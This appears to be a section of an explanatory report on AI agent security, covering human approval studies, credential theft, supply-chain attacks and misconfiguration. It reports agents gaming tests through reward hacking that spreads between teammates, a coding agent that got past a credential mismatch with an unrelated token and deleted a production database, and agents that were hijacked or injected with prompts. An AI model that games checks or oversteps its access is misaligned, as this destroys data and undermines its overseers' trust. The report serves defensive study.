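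So the choice of skills can matter a great deal when the request is harmless. The 17.0% applies to pairs selected for their potential to do harm. The 3.1% for random pairs is probably closer to what careless installation would produce, though it may be too low because the researchers tested each random pair for only one kind of harm. The model mattered here as well. When the prompt gave more help in connecting the two skills, harm occurred in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model.

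### What one skill tells the next

One skill's output can also lead an agent to misuse another skill. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du et al., 2026) tests three ways this can happen. The table gives averages across five to ten models.

| What the earlier skill provides | Harmful outcomes without it | Harmful outcomes with it | Range across models with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target for the next action | 1.4% | 33.6% | 0% to 91.5% |
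| A favourable security review | 1.1% | 83.9% | 25.2% to 100% |
| Advice that resembles authorisation | 15.7% | 34.0% | 7.3% to 88.4% |

The rise in the first row is partly a result of how the test defined harm. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent found a target with one skill and acted on it with another, so an agent with only one skill had almost no way to meet that definition. The differences between models are more informative. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 never completed the harmful sequence, while DeepSeek-V4 did so in 91.5% of trials.

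The second row is stronger evidence, because the agents could install the harmful skill in both conditions. Four of the five models never installed it without the review, but two of those four installed it every time after a favourable review. The agents treated a claim of safety as proof.

In the last row, the agents had to decide whether to approve risky requests. The advice never gave formal permission, but on average it more than doubled the approval rate. GPT-5.4's rate, however, fell slightly, from 9.5% to 7.3%.

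### Risks between agents

Systems made of several agents have the same problem at every handoff. An agent that receives a message from another agent often can't tell whether a statement in it came from a reliable document, came from a stranger's web page or was made up by the sender. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, lists messages between agents among the inputs that agents fail to verify. It notes that an attacker who plants false evidence may not need to plant any instructions. Cascading hallucination in GovTech Singapore's fact-checker is a similar problem without an attacker.

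The limits of what a user authorized can also be lost when one agent passes a task to another. Suppose a user asks one agent to prepare a refund for approval, and that agent tells another to issue the refund. The second agent has a clear instruction from a trusted agent and no way to detect that the user hasn't approved the payment. Passing on the user's original words would help, and so would a payment system that requires proof of approval.

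Agents that each satisfy the Rule of Two can still combine risky capabilities when they work together. For example, one agent might read suppliers' emails but have no private data and no way to pay anyone. A second might have the bank details and make payments but never read emails. Both satisfy the rule, but if the first sends the second a summary of each email, a supplier's text can influence a payment.

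*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) proposes a version of the rule for whole teams, based on tracing how text and data can move between agents. A team breaks this rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach the same agent, and that agent can change state or send something out of the system. The team in the example above fails because both can reach its paying agent. The paper's own payments team satisfies the rule because its agents see only specific fields extracted from a sender's message. This prevents hidden instructions from reaching them, but a false account number in the right field might still get through.

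### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without an attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the test and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agent sessions, about 80% of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

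Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in this record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Developers who tested these agents only on their own would therefore greatly underestimate how often they cheat in a group where a cheat has been accepted.

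Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may act as permission, or that the record may simply show agents a method that works. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label mattered. But most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that the method mattered too.

Catching cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. It is unclear how much of this came from seeing the cheats, because in another experiment 33% of agents cheated with an empty record after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. That sentence alone may encourage cheating, and an operator could easily include something like it in an agent's instructions.

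Warnings worked better, provided they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when honest agents gave no warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Planting a cheater is evidently not enough to make cheating spread, and two problems are too few to establish which kinds of task allow it.

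Behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind study described in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, where agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, including false ones, and agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs there. The automatic check had given these proofs a mark of approval, much like Vaid's accepted label.

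Agents' influence on each other is harder to measure in real incidents than in experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have cheated without it. Vaid's experiments on shared records avoid this problem because Vaid controlled which agents saw a cheat.

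### Policies for whole sequences of tool calls

An operator can respond to composite risk by judging the whole sequence of tool calls rather than each call separately. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. The testers were looking specifically for multi-tool vulnerabilities, so the usual proportion may be lower, but checks on single tools would probably miss many of them.

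Schneider and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a system that gives every tool a policy. The policy states how sensitive the tool's data can be, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted, and whether the tool can send data outside the organisation. Before a session starts, the system combines the policies of all the tools the agent has asked for and keeps the strictest requirement from each. The session's sensitivity is the highest level of any tool in it:

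session level = max(level of tool 1, level of tool 2, …, level of tool n)

The system refuses to start a session whose tools conflict, and it tracks what the agent reads during a session. In one example, an agent reads public documents and then looks up employees' salaries, which raises the session's sensitivity level to Confidential. When the agent later tries to upload a file to an outside service, the system blocks the upload and ends the session. The level cannot fall during a session, so an agent can't escape the restriction by doing something harmless before the upload.

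Combining all the policies can reveal conflicts that checking them in pairs would miss. Suppose one tool can run in network zones 1 and 2, another in zones 2 and 3, and a third in zones 1 and 3. Any two of the tools share a zone, but no zone allows all three.

The experiment tested every combination of 16 policies, covering 32 tools, in two modes. The strict mode requires every tool to have clearance for the session's level. The looser mode lets tools of different levels work together as long as sensitive data can't reach a tool that sends it outside.

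| Combinations blocked | Strict mode | Looser mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Sets of three | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures show how restrictive the rules are, but not how many real tasks they would stop, because Schneider and colleagues did not test the system on real work. Some of the blocks would clearly prevent useful work. In strict mode, an agent can't use both the company wiki and the company database, even though neither tool sends data outside. In both modes, the policy for sending email is incompatible with every other policy, so an assistant that looks up a document and then emails someone about it couldn't run at all.

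Schneider and colleagues argue that blocking too much is better than blocking too little, because an operator can loosen a policy that is too strict but can't recall leaked data. This is reasonable for secrets, but it depends on people loosening policies carefully, and Schneider and colleagues note that developers have an incentive to choose the most permissive policy that lets their tool run.

Another suggestion is to divide long jobs into shorter sessions with fewer tools, but this could bring back the problem of handoffs. If one session produces a confidential summary and another emails it, the protection works only if the second session starts at the Confidential level. An operator can set the starting level, but the default is Public.

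Sensitivity levels also don't record who wrote a piece of text. The clinic's agent reads messages from the public and edits a public website, and it could pass every check because none of its data is secret. The team version of the Rule of Two traces untrusted text, but it would also allow this agent unless the clinic had classified its website as sensitive.

Some useful jobs need a forbidden combination. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the inbox and sends replies has all three of the properties that Meta advises against combining. Meta's main solution is to have a person approve what the assistant sends, but it warns that this can fail if the person approves without looking.

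## When people approve an agent's actions

The argument for making human approval the last safeguard is that a person can recognise a harmful action that guardrails and fixed rules let through. For example, an agent may have permission to delete every old branch in a code repository, but the user knows which ones still matter.

The safeguard works only if the person:

- sees the facts that make the action harmful
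- understands what those facts mean
- has time to check them
- is willing to refuse.

Whether a reviewer rejects a bad action depends partly on the workplace. Someone whose manager expects the agent's work by noon may notice a problem and still approve the action. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on overseeing AI agents, recommends assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

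### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from being asked to approve many actions. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people with this bias discount information that contradicts the machine, and the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

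Fatigue and automation bias can both lead someone to approve a harmful action, but they have different causes. A tired reviewer may distrust the agent and still click through the eightieth request of the day. A reviewer with automation bias may read the first request and approve it because the agent is usually right. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue but may not reduce automation bias, which could get worse as agents become more reliable.

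### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. Claude Code asked the testers to approve its commands in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, but it never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

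Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier, which checks commands in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to work out the full overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

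Human reviewers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their refusals had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Adding them as a second layer would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. This looks like approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

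People approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue from the session can't explain most of the failures. Automation bias may partly explain them. Some testers may also not have understood the commands, or may already have had a habit of clicking through approval requests.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't affect them. Knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier probably didn't block everything, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the earlier test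 on staff traffic.

The classifier would still outperform reviewers even if the experiment considerably understated how many dangerous commands they refuse. If developers working on their own code refused three times as many as the participants did, they would catch 41%, still less than half of the classifier's rate. But the experiment tested typical reviewers, who may be much worse than careful ones. In its March account of auto mode, Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

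### How users treat prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in its March figures. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The experiment is better evidence because it shows how people respond to requests they should refuse.

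Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse an agent. A plan gives them a chance to object before the work starts, while individual commands can number in the dozens and be hard to read. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan that otherwise looked good.

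A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either switched them off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and users refuse 13.6% of them whenever prompts are on, users stop only about 10% of them overall. The true share may be lower, because nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

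Developers describe similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Although 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so actual habits could be worse. One developer interviewed for the paper said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

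*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code the script contains.

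### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for instance, scored 7 for severity.

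Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions involved real work, unlike the experiment, but users chose their own mode. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally would have done their riskiest work under manual approval, so more serious harm could occur in that mode even if the two were equally safe.

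The percentages also leave out sessions that Anthropic's systems didn't flag. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. That would reverse the result. There is no particular reason to think the flagging rates differed this much, but Anthropic doesn't report them. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment.

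### What reviewers see and understand

Independent studies also find that people approve many harmful actions, but the number depends heavily on what the request shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file, and only the earlier steps showed that the file contained the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw the requests in one of four displays.

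| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

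Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The better displays also took about twice as long as the short description, so giving reviewers the relevant facts may leave them short of time. Fifty decisions would take about 28 minutes with the last display and 14 with the short description.

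Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were different, and the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious because half the requests were unsafe. They also made only twelve decisions, so they had little time to get tired. Real reviewers see far fewer dangerous requests among many more harmless ones, so they may perform more like Anthropic's testers.

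People can also miss a problem when they have all the information they need to find it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the programmers could read it, test it and compare it with the requirements. They fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

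Automation bias is a likelier explanation than approval fatigue, because each programmer did only six main tasks. Skill mattered too, as beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Seeing the agent fail may have made programmers more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and reviewing finished code is different from approving a command.

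A hijacked agent makes review even harder because it can mislead the person who relies on it. In Li, Dai and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 people worked on tasks such as choosing a job candidate with agents the researchers had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the attack. An approval request based on the agent's own description of its action would give little protection against such an agent. Hossain and colleagues' display instead takes its facts from separate software that records what the agent actually does.

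*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) tested agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes. Human supervision helped the agents avoid these designs, but it also narrowed the supervisors' attention and added to their mental load.

### Fewer requests

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that if attention is limited, a system that asks about fewer actions may be safer than one that asks about everything. Anthropic's figures suggest roughly when this would be true. Suppose a reviewer who must approve everything catches 5% of dangerous actions, while one who sees only a few requests catches 17% of the dangerous ones among them. The system that asks less often is safer if it sends the reviewer more than 5 ÷ 17, or about 29%, of all dangerous actions, even if it lets the rest run.

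This calculation assumes that fewer requests make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three ways of asking for approval with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

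| Who decided when to ask | Average requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since the assistant asked about every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person, by setting rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model sent all seven overreaching actions to the person and removed only harmless requests. People still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% when they saw every request. Seeing fewer requests evidently didn't make them more careful, though 18 requests may be too few to cause much fatigue.

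The rules did worst because most of them left people to decide on each action as it came up. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. A "never" rule would have blocked the same actions without relying on anyone's attention.

Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. Of the people asked about every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. If that action is excluded, this group blocked 68% of the overreach.

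### Plans and irreversible actions

When people review an agent's plan, they make one larger decision instead of many small ones. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of supervision with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people as much in stopping a problematic action once it appeared. Plan review may therefore prevent some problems, but an operator still needs another control for an agent that departs from its plan.

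Checking an agent's work at intermediate points can also save time. In Zhou, Roy and colleagues' *When Should Users Check?* (2025), well-placed checks cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of the 48 participants preferred them. The study compared speed and preference, so it doesn't show whether these checks would catch more dangerous actions.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new, clearer display of an agent's work with 12 people. The display helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error. With so few participants, the study only suggests that a clearer display can increase trust without improving judgement.

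Another option is to reserve human review for actions that nobody can undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation for irreversible steps and suggests that logs and later checks may be enough for low-risk browsing. This is sensible because a mistaken approval does less harm when someone can reverse the action, and it would also reduce the number of approval requests.

There is little evidence that people review irreversible actions well. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But when the assistant in Yan's study asked to permanently delete an old work timesheet, though the deletion was not part of the task, 12 of the 34 people who saw every request approved it. None of these studies compared people who review only irreversible actions with people who review everything,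 over sessions long enough for fatigue to matter.

An operator can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting known ones among the agent's requests, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. A reviewer who misses several might need a break, more training or a colleague to take over. The operator could also use the measured miss rate for human approval in the expected-harm formula. However, reviewers who know about the planted errors may check more carefully, so that rate would apply only while the operator keeps planting them.

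## Social engineering, stolen credentials and misconfiguration

A thief who steals the access token that an agent uses to open a company's customer records can copy the records directly, without going through the agent. No guardrail inspects the request, and no reviewer gets a chance to refuse it. The only controls that still apply are those in the records system itself, such as a limit on which records the token can open.

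An agent that pays invoices illustrates how social engineering, stolen credentials and misconfiguration differ from prompt injection. A fraudster wants the agent to send them money, but its payment software pays only approved accounts.

- **Prompt injection** deceives the agent. The fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, but the payment fails because the account isn't on the approved list.
- **Social engineering** deceives a person. The fraudster poses as a supplier and persuades an administrator to add the account to the list.
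- **Credential compromise** means that someone else obtains a working password, key or token. The fraudster logs in with the administrator's stolen password and adds the account.
- **Misconfiguration** is a setting that gives more access, or less protection, than the operator intended. Somebody left the list in test mode, so it blocks nothing.

A better guardrail would do little to stop an attacker who deceives an administrator or steals a password, because the agent would be paying an account that the company appeared to have approved. Real incidents often combine several of these failures. For example, a deceived employee may reveal the password to an account with far too much access.

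### What agents change

Social engineering, stolen credentials and misconfiguration are all much older than LLM agents, but agents can make them more harmful. An agent is useful largely because it can work across services, so it may hold tokens for email, files and customer records at once. A token is a piece of text that a service accepts in place of a password, and usually anyone with a copy can use it. Some tokens stay valid until somebody cancels them. In joint guidance on agents, Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn that attackers can steal tokens that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly.

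Agents also act under valid accounts, which makes misuse look authorised. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an invoice agent detects that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a new contract. A thief who uses the agent's token is also hard to spot, because the log shows a trusted account taking permitted actions.

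An agent often inherits all of its user's access, including access the user never needed. Someone who can open every folder on a shared drive may only look at three of them, while an agent searching for an answer might read them all. Operators can make this worse by giving an agent broad permissions at the start and not checking them again. ASD's ACSC describes a purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. In this example, an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments.

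### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs security patches can change files on all the company's devices. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and delete the firewall logs. The employee doesn't have permission to delete the logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them.

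This isn't prompt injection, because nobody planted instructions in anything the agent read. Prompt injection can also produce a confused deputy, as when a stranger's email makes an assistant forward its user's private messages.

The mistake is to check only whether the agent may do something. A safer rule allows an action only if it belongs to three sets at once:

permitted actions = agent's rights ∩ requester's rights ∩ what the task needs

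The requester's rights stop the employee in the example, but they wouldn't stop the agent from deleting logs for an administrator who asked only for a patch, because the administrator is allowed to delete logs. Only the last set rules that out, and it is the hardest to write down because users rarely say exactly what a task includes. The rule also gives less protection when a thief has the requester's own credentials.

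### Tokens stolen from an AI service

Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Its owner, Salesloft, stored tokens that connected Drift to those companies' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. In August 2025 a thief used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from those systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

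One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent part of the next few days studying it. On 17 August the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

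Salesforce's access controls worked as designed, because the thief presented valid tokens. In Google's advisory on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the thefts did not stem from a flaw in the core Salesforce platform. The failure was at Salesloft. According to its statement, quoted by CyberScoop, the attacker got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens from there. Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft from its logs despite the thief's attempt to hide it, but it learned of the problem only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August.

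Cloudflare recommends giving outside applications as little access as possible, replacing their keys regularly and restricting the internet addresses they can connect from. The address restriction would probably have helped most, since a stolen token would not have worked from the thief's own machines. Cloudflare also began replacing its integration keys every week. The thief first logged in about four and a half days before the main theft, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had about a 65% chance of falling between the two. But the thief could have moved faster, or taken the new token from Drift as well.

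Storing many customers' tokens in one place also changes the pattern of losses. If 700 companies each keep their own tokens and each has a 1% chance of losing them in a given year, about seven companies would lose tokens in a typical year. If a single vendor with the same 1% chance holds all the tokens, the long-run average is still seven companies a year, but most years would have no losses and about one year in 100 would affect all 700.

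### How far a stolen token reaches

A team can estimate in advance how much a theft would expose. Suppose a support agent works around the clock, handling 200 of a company's 100,000 customer cases a day, and each leaked case costs the company $50. The company could give the agent one token that opens every case, or a separate token for each case it works on. Either kind could expire after 15 minutes or last until somebody cancels it. The table shows what a thief could open by copying all the agent's tokens once, after the agent has run for a year.

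| What each token opens | Expiry | Cases within reach | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | None | 100,000 | $5 million |
| Every case | 15 minutes | 100,000, if the thief is quick | Up to $5 million |
| One case | None | 73,000 | $3.65 million |
| One case | 15 minutes | About 2 | About $100 |

Neither short expiry nor narrow scope does much alone. A broad token that expires after fifteen minutes still gives an attacker time to copy a great deal, as the three-minute theft at Cloudflare shows. If tokens are narrow but never expire, the agent would accumulate 73,000 of them in a year, one for each case, assuming no case comes up twice.

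A thief who stays inside the system can keep collecting new tokens. Over eight days, the narrow, short-lived tokens would expose 1,600 cases and cost $80,000, still less than 2% of the loss from the broad, lasting one. Expiry also limits the loss only if the thief can't renew the tokens. Many services also issue a longer-lasting "refresh" token that can be exchanged for new short-lived ones, and the Drift thief took refresh tokens too.

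If the chance of a theft is 1% a month, the broad, lasting token adds $50,000 a month to the company's expected harm. A perfect guardrail would remove the $85,000 a month that remained in the earlier example, but it would not reduce this $50,000.

### A deceived developer

Axios is a free software library that programs use to exchange data over the web. Agents and the programs they write depend on libraries like it. In March 2026 attackers deceived its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. They posed as the founder of a well-known company and invited him to a convincing copy of the company's online workspace, according to The Hacker News (2026), which links them to North Korea. Solar Designer's *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), a mailing-list post, quotes Saayman's report that the attackers gained access to his computer this way.

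The attacker then used Saayman's account on npm, the registry that distributes the library, to publish two versions containing malicious code. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026) warned that this code was designed to run when someone installed the library. According to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*, the malicious versions were available for about three hours, and Axios has more than 300 million downloads a week. At an even rate, that is over five million downloads in three hours, although many would have been of older, safe versions.

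The project already had a strong control. The security company TrendAI notes that every legitimate release in the main series came from an automated system that verified the release's origin. But the registry evidently still accepted releases published directly from the maintainer's account, so the attacker could bypass that system. Blocking direct releases would have made the attack harder, though perhaps not impossible for someone who controlled the maintainer's computer.

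Users could also have protected themselves by waiting to install new releases. Datadog Security Labs, whose parent company was affected, recommends such a delay, called a "cooldown". These versions were available for less than a day, so even a one-day cooldown would have been enough to avoid them. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

Malicious packages are a risk for coding agents because these agents install libraries themselves, often without anyone checking which ones. Limiting which websites an agent can reach may not prevent the installation, since the package registry is likely to be on the approved list, but it could stop the malicious code from contacting its owner afterward. Keeping valuable access tokens out of the agent's environment would reduce the harm further, because there would be less to steal.

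### A setting that allowed too much

The cloud hosting company Vercel had a breach in April 2026 that began with Context.ai, which offered a workspace where agents could act in a user's other applications. Vercel had never bought the service, but at least one employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" when asked for permissions. Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to its Google Workspace, the system that holds company email and documents.

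An attacker broke into Context.ai and stole its users' tokens. Trend Micro traces the break-in to credential-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached customers' environment variables, settings that often contain passwords and keys.

Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it back later, but the attacker read variables that customers had not marked. Vercel initially identified a limited subset of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes. Vercel believes the tool's breach could have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

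Requiring an administrator to approve outside applications would probably have stopped the attack at the start. Making "sensitive" the default for these variables would have reduced the harm, and Vercel has since strengthened the defaults. Context.ai has an interest in drawing attention to Vercel's settings, and Vercel's bulletin doesn't discuss them. Still, neither company disputes that the employee's use of the tool gave the attacker a way in. A risk assessment that covered only the agents Vercel had officially adopted would have missed it.

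### An agent with access it didn't need

Also in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, with no attacker involved. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the agent, running Claude in the coding tool Cursor, was working in a staging environment, a practice copy of the live system. When a credential didn't match, it searched for a way around the problem and found a token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

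The hosting company, Railway, had several protections in place, according to its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers could limit a token to one project or even one environment, but the agent's token gave access to everything in the account. Railway admits that its design didn't make the narrower choice obvious. Its dashboard also held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the API the agent used deleted data immediately.

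Early accounts reported that the backups were gone too. Railway says they only appeared to be missing, and that it recovered all of the customer's data. The recovery depended on copies that the customer couldn't see.

A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. The 48-hour delay, which Railway has now added to its API, would have made the deletion easy to reverse. The delay is the more general protection because some agents need to work on live systems, where a narrow token would still let them delete the wrong thing. Neither measure would stop an agent from reading confidential data, which nobody can undo.

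*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file, collected the computer's environment variables instead, and exposed working passwords.

### Are these just ordinary security failures?

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight, leading to a 13-hour outage in Amazon's cloud. Amazon responded that the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning one with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It said the December 2025 disruption affected only one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and denied the report of a second outage.

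Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous whoever holds them, but permissions determine only what the holder can do. If the Financial Times report is correct, the misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the system, but not why it did. Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which limits bad decisions as well as misconfigured permissions.

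One can test whether a breach depended on an agent by imagining ordinary software with the same access in its place. The Drift theft would have happened the same way if Drift had been a simple contact form with the same tokens, because the thief did not need to deceive its AI. The same is true of Axios, which involved no agent. The Vercel breach was also mostly ordinary, although people may be more willing to choose "Allow All" for a product meant to work across all their applications.

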